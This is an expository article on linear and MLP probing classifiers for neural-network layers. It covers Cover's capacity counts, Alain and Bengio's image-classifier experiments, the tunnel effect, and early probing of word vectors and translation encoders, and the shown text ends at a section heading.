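# Linear classifier probes of neural-network layers, from image classifiers to language models

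## What a probe is and what it can fit by itself

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they can read some property of the input from them. The property may be the part of speech of a word, the object in a photograph or the truth of a sentence. Groups in computer vision and language research independently took up the method around 2016, and it is now among the most widely used tools for studying what language models encode. Probing results are easy to produce but hard to interpret, because the probe also learns, and some of what it gets right may come from its own training labels rather than from the network under study.

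A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations for each input, and this list can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Training adjusts the network's weights. To probe the network, researchers keep the weights fixed, feed in inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer.

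### The parts of a probing experiment

The usual notation comes from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). An original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, such as a film review to a prediction of whether the reviewer liked the film. At layer *l* it produces a representation *f_l(x)*, the vector of activations. The researcher picks a property *z*, such as the part of speech of each word, and assembles a probing dataset of inputs labeled with their correct values of *z*. The probe *g* learns to predict *z* from *f_l(x)*, and its score is usually its accuracy on examples held out from its training. Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the original model and the original model's training data. Changing any of these may change the score, although papers tend to report it as a fact about the model alone.

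A linear probe has the form

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the representation, *W* holds one row of weights per class and *b* one constant, the bias, per class. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each sum and divides by the total, which turns the sums into probabilities. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the training examples, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out, this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their probes also send no training signal back into the original model, which stays exactly as it was.

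The main alternative is the MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron), which has one or more hidden layers of its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the version with one hidden layer as

softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*))

leaving out the biases. The two formulas look alike, but the sizes differ a good deal. For a 1,000-dimensional representation and 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has about 45,000 weights. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, which was Hewitt and Liang's default, has over a million.

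### Linear separability and the XOR pattern

With two classes, a linear probe places a flat boundary in the space of representations, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. The classes are linearly separable if some flat boundary has all of one class on one side and all of the other on the opposite side.

Even four points can be labeled so that no line separates the two classes. In the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, the points are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a point is positive when exactly one of its coordinates is 1. A separating line would need weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a bias *b* such that *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* are positive while *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* are negative. Adding the first pair makes *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* positive, but adding the second pair makes it negative, so no such line exists.

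If each point is given a third coordinate, the product *x*₁*x*₂, a plane can separate the positive points from the negative ones, because the weighted sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ − ½ equals +½ for the positive points and −½ for the negative ones. The engineer Thomas Cover used the same method on a larger scale in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), adding products of coordinates to the data so that spheres and other curved surfaces became flat boundaries in a space with more dimensions.

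A linear probe on layer 5 succeeds if the original model has already computed the product by that layer. An MLP probe can compute the product itself with two hidden units, since ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) equals 1 on the positive points and 0 on the others. A perfect score from the MLP probe therefore doesn't show whether the original model or the probe computed the product. However, a model may represent a property in a nonlinear form that it can use, and a linear probe would then miss the property entirely. Researchers have defended both kinds of probe on these grounds.

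### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

Linear probes can memorize too, so using only linear probes does not remove the problem. A probe's capacity is the number of different labelings of the same representations that it can fit, whatever the labels mean. For flat boundaries, this number can be calculated exactly. The result is usually attributed to Cover's 1965 paper, though Cover credits several earlier proofs.

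Take *N* points in *d* dimensions. With two classes there are 2^*N* ways to label them. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that any *d* of them are linearly independent, and consider only planes through the origin. Let *C*(*N*, *d*) be the number of labelings that such a plane can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Suppose a plane separates the old points under some labeling. If a separating plane can pass exactly through the new point, then a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, and one old labeling becomes two. If not, it stays one. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labelings that double is *C*(*N*, *d* − 1), and

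*C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1).

A single point has two labelings. Working up from there gives

*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)].

*C*(*N*, *d*) equals 2^*N* when *N* is at most *d*, so a plane can separate every labeling. At *N* = 2*d* it equals half of 2^*N*. The formula also covers probes with a bias, because a bias is equivalent to one more coordinate fixed at 1. The four XOR points then count as points in three dimensions, and *C*(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a plane can separate all of the 16 labelings except XOR and its reverse.

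A linear probe with no bias on a 1,000-dimensional layer can reach 100% accuracy on 1,000 inputs labeled by coin toss, because finding its weights only requires solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns. With 1,800 inputs, it can fit all but about one in a million of the possible labelings. With 2,000 it can fit half, and with 2,200 only about one in 100,000. Cover concluded that such a classifier has a natural capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

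Real experiments sometimes use fewer training examples than the activation space has dimensions. *Before the Choice* (2026), for example, describes a probe trained on 2,625 examples in a space of 5,376 dimensions. If the representations of those examples are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labels assigned to them. The paper notes that its probes can overfit substantially.

Cover's count overstates how much a probe can memorize when activations are redundant, as those of real networks tend to be, because the points are then not in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) reworked the count for such data in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* and found that capacity depends on the number of dimensions the data span. If the representations in a 1,000-dimensional layer all lie in a 50-dimensional flat subspace, and are in general position within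 it, a linear probe can fit only half of all labelings at 100 points, rather than at 2,000. The width of a layer therefore sets an upper limit on what a linear probe can memorize there, and the actual limit may be far lower.

Adding a hidden layer increases the number of patterns a probe can fit. Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks*, extended the count to networks whose first hidden layer consists of on–off threshold units, and found a maximum capacity of 2*n* patterns per hidden unit for *n* inputs. Ten such units on a 1,000-dimensional layer could fit up to 20,000 patterns. The result does not cover ReLU units, so it gives only a rough idea of scale for MLP probes.

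Cover's count assumes that the points stay fixed while the labels vary. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses it to argue that a probe with ten hidden neurons could not have memorized its labels, because a linear classifier in ten dimensions can fit every labeling of at most 11 points in general position, and the rarer class contained 48 distinct questions. This misapplies the count, because the probe's first layer also learned from the labels and could move the points to make them easier to separate before the ten-dimensional step. The whole probe had 53,781 parameters. The paper has better evidence from leaving out one question at a time, where the probe was right on 29 of the 48 questions it had not seen (60%), against 37.3% for guessing at its usual rate.

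Held-out examples are the standard guard against memorization, and the training score alone is worth little. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) expect most probes to reach almost perfect accuracy on their training data. They also found that commonly used datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and tried to calculate how many are enough. For a 4,096-dimensional representation, they estimate that 65,536 training examples bring a linear probe's accuracy to within 0.039 of the best achievable. That estimate looks too optimistic. They count 2³² × (*D* + 1) possible probes, where *D* is the number of dimensions, but *D* + 1 weights with 2³² possible values each give (2³²) raised to the power *D* + 1. With the larger number, the same formula yields a margin above 1, which guarantees nothing. Their measured scores still mostly stayed within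 the narrower margins, so the error is more a problem for the proof than for probing on datasets of that size.

Accuracy on held-out examples can still come from memorization, because a probe can learn a label for each word in the training set and reuse it when the same word appears in the test set.

### Information and ease of access

It is tempting to describe a successful probe as showing that a layer "contains information" about the property. Information theory gives this phrase an exact meaning, and the exact meaning turns out to be less helpful than one might hope. The mutual information between a property *z* and a representation *h* is

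*I*(*z*; *h*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *h*)

where *H*(*z*) is the entropy of the property, the uncertainty about it in bits, and *H*(*z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. If half of a set of photographs show a lion, the uncertainty is one bit, and a representation that settles the matter carries one bit of mutual information. Belinkov notes that one can regard training a probe as estimating this quantity.

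The difficulty is the data processing inequality. If a network computes *h*₂ from *h*₁ alone, then

*I*(*z*; *h*₂) ≤ *I*(*z*; *h*₁).

Processing can lose information about the property *z* but cannot add any, so the raw input holds at least as much information about *z* as any layer computed from it. For example, the pixels of a photograph hold at least as much as the last layer of an image classifier. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the same image file in hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the picture, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only by looking at the picture.

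Hewitt and Liang conclude that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing of the input. So when a linear probe scores better on a late layer than on an early one, the network has rearranged existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use, without creating any. Most people who probe a layer seem to want to know whether this has happened, but the result, unlike mutual information, depends on the kind of probe.

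### What to compare a score with

Belinkov asks the reader to suppose that a probe scores 87.8. Is that high or low? By itself the number has no answer.

The simplest comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the most frequent label. If 90% of the sentences in a dataset are in the present tense, a probe with 87.8% accuracy does worse than this baseline. Some researchers also set an upper reference point, such as human performance or the score of a dedicated model trained on the task without being limited to frozen representations.

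The random-encoder baseline is a more demanding comparison. It is the score of the same probe on a network with the same design but untrained weights. An untrained network still passes along a scrambled version of its input, which a probe can often use well. Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers lowered a probe's error on images of handwritten digits. The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is a better estimate of what training contributed than the raw score, but it does not show how much of either score is due to the probe itself.

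Researchers can also test a probe by changing the labels, but what the test measures depends on how they change them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicts, from a language model's activations, beliefs about the hidden state of a random process. As a check, the researchers shuffled the labels across the training examples, retrained the probe and tested it on correctly labeled data. A retrained probe should fail this test however large its capacity, because shuffled labels contain no information about new examples. The test can therefore expose a flaw in the evaluation, but it measures memorization poorly. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem by giving each word in the vocabulary one random label wherever it occurs, so a probe that memorizes the labels can also predict them in new sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy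 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe that beats its baselines on held-out data shows that the property can be decoded from the representation, at least by that kind of probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit methods based on description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representations, with moving the field to the question of how easily a property can be decoded. Whether the original model uses the property is a separate question. A layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and the researcher trains the probe after the original model is finished, without taking into account what the model goes on to do with the representation. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the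 output changes.

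## Image classifiers: the 2016 experiments of Alain and Bengio

Alain and Bengio gave the probe its name, but other researchers in computer vision had already trained classifiers on the inner layers of finished networks. Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, wanted to measure how much simpler a classification problem becomes from one layer to the next. For every pair of images, they compared the representations *h* and *h′* at a given layer with a Gaussian kernel,

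*k*(*h*, *h′*) = exp(−‖*h* − *h′*‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 when the two representations coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the constant σ. A method called kernel principal component analysis turns the table of similarities into a list of coordinates for each image, with the directions of greatest variation first. Montavon and colleagues kept the first *d* coordinates, fitted a linear classifier to them and recorded its error. By this measure, a layer has a good representation if the error is low with only a few coordinates. The method is not quite a linear probe, because the coordinates are nonlinear functions of the activations.

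They tested it on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 10,000 small grayscale pictures of animals and vehicles from CIFAR. Later layers allowed simpler and more accurate classifiers, but where the improvement came depended on the network's design. On the digits, a plain fully connected network separated the classes mainly in its first layers. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, did more of the separation in its last layers.

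A weakness of the design is that the researchers measured the error on the same 10,000 images they had used to train the networks, which had reached a training error of 2.5%. They fit the linear classifier on half of the images and checked it on the other half, but the network had already learned the labels of both halves. On new images, a fully connected network of this kind got 48.1% of the gray CIFAR pictures wrong, even after training on the full dataset. Some of the apparent simplicity of the late layers may therefore come from memorized labels.

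Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, came closer to a modern probe. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and fixed its weights. They then trained linear classifiers on the activations of successive layers to recognize the objects in two other image collections. Accuracy on the larger one, Caltech-256, rose from 24.6% at layer 1 to 65.6% at layer 5 and 71.7% at layer 7. Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 44.8% at layer 1 to 86.2% at layer 5, then fell to 85.5% at layer 7, a difference within the margin of error.

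*From Pixels to Sentiment* (2016), which appeared six months before the first version of Alain and Bengio's paper, reports a clearer exception. It describes linear classifiers trained on each layer of a network that predicts the sentiment of a picture. The classifiers on the fifth convolutional layer and the pooling step after it scored below the one on the fourth convolutional layer, but those on the fully connected layers that followed scored above it. The paper suggests that a layer may transform its input in a way that becomes useful only in later layers.

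### Probes as thermometers

Alain and Bengio gave such classifiers a more general purpose. By the data processing inequality, later layers add no information about the class of an image, yet deep networks need many layers to classify well. This is because the final layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to put the data into a form that it can separate. They therefore proposed replacing the usual notion of information with "immediate suitability for a linear classifier".

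Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Like a thermometer, a probe should not change what it measures. When a network trains, backpropagation works back through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. The results form the gradient, which determines how the weights change. Alain and Bengio block the gradient where a probe attaches to the network, and their diagrams mark this point with a diode, an electrical component that lets current flow in only one direction. Without the block, training the probe would also alter the layer and make its classes easier to separate.

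Engineers sometimes want the gradient from an extra classifier to flow back into the network. Inception, an image classifier from Google, has such a classifier partway through, called an "auxiliary head". In the first version of their paper, from October 2016, Alain and Bengio tested the same idea on a fully connected network with 128 layers. Networks of this design had stopped training properly at around 64 layers. The 128-layer network became trainable when it had an extra classifier every 16 layers, each contributing to the training error. These classifiers look like probes, but they change the network, so they cannot be used to measure what it would have done without them.

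Blocking the gradient also makes probing faster. Since the original model does not change, researchers can compute its activations once and save them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images per second from a hard drive. At these rates, one pass over ImageNet takes about three and a half hours when running the network and less than four minutes when reading saved activations.

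### Layers with random weights

The first experiment on real images used a small convolutional network for MNIST, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every operation and measured their error before training the network. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified about 8% of the test digits. A few layers later, the error had fallen to 2%, although all the weights up to that point were random.

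Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU. This makes sense because a convolution computes only weighted sums of pixels, and a weighted sum of those is also a weighted sum of pixels. A linear probe after the convolution can therefore fit only what a linear probe on the pixels could already fit. The ReLU removes this limit, just as adding the product of two coordinates makes the XOR pattern linearly separable. After ten passes through the training data, the error fell at every stage except the first fully connected layer before its ReLU, where it rose slightly. That stage also computes only weighted sums.

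Random layers can also make a label harder for a linear probe to predict. In another test in the paper's first version, the inputs were lists of 128 random numbers, and the label was the sign of a fixed weighted sum of them, so a linear probe on the input made almost no errors. Alain and Bengio passed these inputs through 32 untrained layers of 128 units each and repeated the test on 100 such datasets. The average error rose with depth toward 50%, the rate for random guessing. They suggest that this is one reason why very deep networks fail to train, because a last layer that receives useless inputs at the start sends back a useless gradient.

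The two results differ because the raw digits were not linearly separable, so new nonlinear features could help, whereas the artificial data already were, so random layers could only make them less separable. An untrained network may therefore score above or below the raw input, and researchers need to measure its score for each task. On MNIST, random weights cut the linear probe's error by three quarters, so an error of 2% at a trained layer would not show that training had helped.

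### ResNet-50 and Inception v3

The first version of the paper covered only small networks. Alain and Bengio had also trained an Inception model for two to three weeks, saving a copy every hour, but then realized that they could not train about 20 probes on each copy, or at least 6,700 in total. The last version, from November 2018, adds results for two large classifiers trained on ImageNet, using far fewer probes.

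In ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio placed probes on the input and on the network's 16 blocks, each a group of layers that adds its output to its input. On validation images, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input, little better than guessing among 1,000 classes, to 0.31 at the last block. In the last version of their paper, they conclude from results like these that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, meaning that it rises at each step. This claim is not in the conclusion of the first version.

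To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel, the output of one filter across all positions in the image, to a single number. The early blocks have 256 channels and the last ones 2,048, so the last probes had eight times as many inputs as the early ones, and therefore more capacity. If the researchers reduced the raw image in the same way, its probe had only three inputs, one per color, and could hardly have achieved an error rate below 0.99.

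The comparison is fairer in the middle of the network, where six successive blocks all have 1,024 channels. The error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across these blocks. That is 26 of the 68 percentage points it fell over the whole network, so the number of inputs cannot explain the entire trend. Another bias may remain, because one number per channel does not record where in the image a filter responded. Losing this information probably raises the error more in early layers, whose filters respond to small local details.

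The largest layer of Inception v3 has 426,320 activations, so a linear probe on all of them would need 426 million weights to cover the 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio instead gave each probe 1,000 activations chosen at random. The error again fell almost steadily with depth, and early in training the auxiliary head performed slightly better than the main output. They admit that the sampling was unfair, since a probe on a layer of 4,000 activations received a quarter of them and a probe on the largest layer about one in 400. They point out that 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 activations, which makes most of the comparisons less uneven.

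Alain and Bengio also worried that a probe with enough features could fit random labels. By Cover's count, a linear classifier on all 426,320 activations could fit up to half of the possible two-way labelings of about 850,000 images, which is most of ImageNet. A classifier on 1,000 activations could do the same for only 2,000 images. Randomly sampling activations therefore nearly eliminated the risk of memorization, but it made the measurement of each layer noisier.

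Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use probes with several layers, as others had suggested to them. Such probes would lose the convexity that makes linear ones easy to train, and they would raise the odd possibility of placing a probe inside the probe. A more serious objection, which neither reason covers, is that a multilayer probe can perform part of the network's computation itself.

### Sixty-three idle layers

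Alain and Bengio got their most practical result from another 128-layer network for MNIST. This time they added a long skip connection that carried the input directly to layer 64, alongside the output of layer 63. This made the network trainable. They expected the second half to learn first and wanted to see whether the first half would then become useful too.

Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer network with a skip connection from the input to layer 64. The probes showed that error fell only in the second half of the network, and that layers 1 to 63 contributed nothing even after long training. Their weights were not zero, but no useful signal passed through them. The training error did not reveal this, because it kept falling as it would in a healthy network.

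It is fairly safe to infer that the network did not use these layers, because it could easily bypass them, though a failed linear probe alone would not prove this. The experiment also limits the claim that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, because the 128-layer network trained successfully even though half of its layers did nothing to separate the classes.

Alain and Bengio were surprised by how regular the trend was in their other networks and thought it deserved further investigation. They note that training requires linear separability only at the last layer. A network could in principle make the classes less separable halfway through and still separate them at the end.

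### Later tests on image classifiers

Later work found an even more regular pattern in some classifiers. Let *D_l* be the spread of the representations within each class after layer *l*, relative to the spread between classes. In fully connected networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, each layer reduced this ratio by about the same factor, so that

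*D_l* ≈ ρ^*l* × *D*₀

for some constant ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.8, for example, ten layers bring the ratio down to 11% of its original value. Researchers call this the law of data separation, though "law" may be too strong. In the *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, an even division of labor is only one of several possible outcomes. Depending on the noise in training and the nonlinearity of the network, the shallow layers may do more of the separating, or the deep ones may.

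The ratio can fall without changing a probe's accuracy, because once a flat boundary separates the classes, the points within each class can draw closer together without affecting the score. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found roughly this in networks that are large for their task. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to each layer. By layer 7, the probe reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. In the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, accuracy barely moved while the representations collapsed into about as many dimensions as there were classes.

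The layers in the flat stretch may still contribute to the network's performance. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values, performance dropped sharply. But this test is hard to interpret, because random weights in the middle of a trained network disrupt the input to every later layer.

Probes trained on other labels gave stronger evidence against the monotonicity claim. The same researchers took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained probes to recognize ten classes from another dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and declined from there. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) reports that accuracy on the dataset used for training rises monotonically with depth, whereas accuracy on other datasets falls rapidly after the early part of the network. The paper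 adds that, if this holds generally, researchers should reconsider their habit of taking features from the second-to-last layer.

The tunnel effect may be weaker in the networks from the earlier studies. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel, the run of late layers that add little accuracy, is shorter when a network learns more classes. ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached 95% of its final accuracy by layer 20 of 34 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and by layer 29 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which would help to explain why Alain and Bengio's curve for ResNet-50 kept improving to the last block, and why the late layers of Zeiler and Fergus's network did well on other datasets.

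### Models trained without labels

All of these networks learned from labeled images, and their last layer had to separate the same classes that the probes were tested on, or similar ones. Self-supervised models learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture, so they have no classifier to score. The standard way to evaluate them is to train a linear probe with ImageNet labels and report its accuracy, which is known as linear probing or linear evaluation. Researchers use it to rank models rather than to compare layers, and it can undervalue a model that represents the classes in a nonlinear form.

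In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of five image models on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the final layers in four of them: ViT, which was trained on labels; BEiT and MAE, which were trained to reconstruct hidden patches of images; and DINOv2, which was trained to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. In the fifth model, AIM, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. AIM is autoregressive, meaning it was trained to predict each patch of an image from the patches before it.

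In language models, the last layer is seldom the best. Skean and colleagues scored the representations at every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next word of a text, and BERT, which fills in missing words. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Only some of the tasks involve training a classifier. Others test whether texts on similar subjects form clusters, or whether the representations can rank texts by relevance, so the results don't reflect linear separability alone. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which the intermediate layers of many models best match human brain activity.

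The likely reason is that the last layer of a language model has to predict a word, and a representation that suits this prediction may not suit classifying texts by topic or sentiment. Skean and colleagues attribute the peak in the middle layers to autoregressive training, because AIM shows the same peak as Pythia and the other image models do not. The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on a single autoregressive image model. BERT, which is not autoregressive, also had intermediate layers that outperformed its last.

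Their second argument concerns compression. For a single text, they measure how widely the representations of its tokens spread out, using the entropy

*S* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the *i*-th principal direction. If all the vectors lie along one line, *S* is 0, and if they spread evenly over 100 directions, it is log 100. In Pythia the entropy dips in the middle layers, around the depth where the scores on the tasks are best. Skean and colleagues take this to mean that the middle layers filter out noise and keep what matters. In Masarczyk and colleagues' image classifiers, on the other hand, compression went together with worse results on new classes. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because one describes the spread of tokens within a text and the other the spread of images across a dataset. A layer can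 compress the words of each text into a few directions and still keep different texts far apart, whereas the tunnel removes differences between images that a new set of labels may need.

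## Translation encoders: the separate start in language research

Language researchers came to probing through word vectors, which are simpler than the layers of a network. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents one word. In the kind common around 2015, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Programs such as word2vec learn these vectors from large collections of text by predicting which words appear near each other, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Researchers mostly evaluated the vectors by checking whether related words had similar ones, usually only in English, or whether using them in a larger system, such as a parser, improved its performance. Neither test showed what information about a word its vector contained.

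### Classifiers on word vectors

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict grammatical properties from a single word's vector. The properties were the word's part of speech, gender, case, number and tense, its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and that other word's part of speech. The experiments covered six kinds of vector and seven languages, including Basque and Swedish.

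Köhn chose linear classifiers because their accuracy reflects how the vectors are laid out. A linear classifier picks the class with the highest weighted sum. If one class has the highest sum at two points, it also has the highest sum everywhere on the straight line between them, so each class occupies a single convex region. High accuracy therefore means that most words of a class lie together in one such region. Bansal, Gimpel and Livescu had earlier sorted word vectors into 1,000 clusters without labels, then matched each cluster to a part of speech. Their accuracy was 85.8% with vectors trained on a few neighboring words at a time, but 81.1% with vectors trained on more neighbors. Köhn's classifier reached 94.4% with both, so the drop probably came from the clustering, not the vectors.

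A fixed vector also limits the score. The word *put* can be past or present, but a classifier given only its vector must give the same answer every time, so it can do no better than choosing the most common label for each word. Köhn estimated this limit from the training data, and the better vectors came close to it on all seven tasks.

However, a list of each word's most common label would reach the same ceiling without any vectors. By Cover's count, a linear classifier on 200-dimensional vectors can memorize the labels of 200 words, and the 200 most frequent words make up around half of ordinary English text. Memorization could therefore explain some of the accuracy, but hardly all of it, because the vocabularies were far larger.

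Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, presented at the same conference, by testing the classifier on words left out of its training data. They tested whether word vectors, which capture that Italy is more like Spain than like Germany, also hold specific facts about a country. They took 1,000-dimensional vectors for 260 countries and trained a separate logistic regression, the two-class form of a linear probe, for each of 954 attributes in Freebase, a public database. The attributes included latitude, income per person and World Bank membership.

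The training set contained 156 countries, 60% of the total, which is few enough for a linear classifier on 1,000 dimensions to memorize. On the unseen countries, accuracy on the yes-or-no attributes was 90%, compared with 86% for always giving the more common answer and 96% for a model that received the Freebase facts as input. For numerical attributes, Gupta and colleagues ranked the countries and measured how far each prediction was from its correct place. The typical error was 22% of the length of the list, compared with 35% for guessing the average.

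The classifiers predicted telephone calling codes well, although nothing about a country's culture or economy determines its code. Calling codes follow geography. Those beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. On numerical ISO codes, which follow alphabetical order, the classifiers did worse than the baseline. The vectors probably contain information about location, which the classifiers use to predict the calling code. A probe's success with one property can always be due to a correlated property.

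### Shi, Padhi and Knight's translation encoders

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) applied linear classifiers to the internal states of a neural translation system, rather than to the word vectors it takes as input, to find out whether it had picked up grammar as a by-product of learning to translate. Some older translation systems used parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence group into phrases, but the neural systems learned only from sentences paired with their translations.

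In their systems, an encoder read the English sentence one word at a time and updated its state after each word. A decoder then produced the translation, starting from the encoder's final state. The decoder received nothing else from the encoder, so that state had to summarize the whole sentence. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which keep a "cell state" that can carry information across many words. Each had two layers of 1,000 units.

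Shi and colleagues trained an English–French translation system and recorded its final states for 10,000 English sentences. They fit a logistic regression to 9,000 of them to predict whether the sentence was active or passive, and tested it on the other 1,000. The probe misclassified 72 of the test sentences (92.8% accuracy), while always answering "active" would have misclassified the 172 passive ones (82.8% accuracy).

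They repeated the test on an autoencoder, a system trained to reproduce its input, in this case an English sentence. The probe scored 82.7%, no better than always answering "active". Yet the autoencoder copied sentences very well. In the paper's main experiments, one of this kind scored 89 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely output matches a reference text. Its final state must therefore have contained nearly everything about the sentence, including whether it was passive, but not in a form that a weighted sum could use. This is perhaps the clearest early example in language research of the difference between what information a representation contains and how easily it can be read.

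For the main experiments, Shi and colleagues compared five encoders. Two came from translation systems, one into French and one into German. As a lower bound, they used two autoencoders, one for normal English sentences and one for sentences with scrambled word order. As an upper bound, they trained a neural parser with the same design, which "translates" an English sentence into its parse tree. They did not include a random-encoder baseline, so they could compare training to translate only with training to copy.

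They probed for five labels. Three described the sentence: its voice, its tense and the sequence of phrases at the top of its parse tree. The other two described each word: its part of speech and the smallest phrase containing it. On voice and tense, the translation encoders and the parser reached about 95%, while the autoencoders again did no better than always guessing the most common label. On the other three labels, all five encoders beat that baseline, but the translation encoders did much better than the autoencoders.

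The lower layer predicted word-level labels better, and the upper layer predicted sentence-level labels better, especially tense. Shi and colleagues suggest that local features stay in the lower layer and more abstract ones move to the upper layer. They also gradually removed the units with the smallest weights until ten were left, and these predicted voice and tense almost as well as all 1,000. Accuracy on parts of speech in the translation encoders fell a good deal, which means this information was spread over many units.

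### Decoding whole parse trees

A logistic regression cannot output a parse tree, so for this task Shi and colleagues used a much more powerful probe. They kept each encoder fixed, attached a new LSTM decoder, and trained the decoder on about eight million sentences to write the tree as a string of brackets and labels. They scored the trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the system found. They also counted the edits needed to turn each predicted tree into the correct one.

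| What the encoder learned to produce | F1 on accepted trees | Accepted trees, of 2,416 | F1 on 569 shared sentences | Edits per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled English | 46.6 | 818 | 58.7 | 34.4 |
| English | 59.4 | 796 | 70.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 80.3 | 974 | 85.4 | 17.1 |
| French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| Parse trees | 89.6 | 2,362 | 93.8 | 11.5 |

The first column of scores compares the systems unfairly, because the scoring software rejected any tree with the wrong number of words. It accepted fewer than half of the trees from the translation encoders but nearly all of those from the parser. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the systems on the 569 sentences for which all five produced an acceptable tree. These sentences averaged 12.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the full test set. On them, the French encoder's lead over the English autoencoder shrank from 20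 points to 16. The encoders rank in nearly the same order by edit count, which covers almost every sentence, with German slightly ahead of French.

Shi and colleagues warned that the new decoder was "a highly non-linear method" and would raise the scores by itself. They therefore drew conclusions only from comparisons between encoders. The result for the scrambled-word autoencoder supports their caution. Nothing in its training required it to learn English sentence structure, but the decoder still reached an F1 of 47 from its states.

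The comparisons also depend on the decoder. Shi and colleagues point out that one could recover the English sentence with the autoencoder's own decoder and then run an ordinary parser on it. The autoencoder copied so accurately that this would probably give good trees. The gap in the table therefore shows how easily one type of decoder could learn to find the tree in each encoder's states. The grammatical information in the translation encoders was also far from complete. On the shared sentences, their trees had about 86% of the parts of speech right, and the mistakes led to wrongly attached phrases. Giving the main word of a phrase the wrong part of speech caused more than 16 times as many misplaced brackets as it did in the parser's trees.

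### Morphology in translation models

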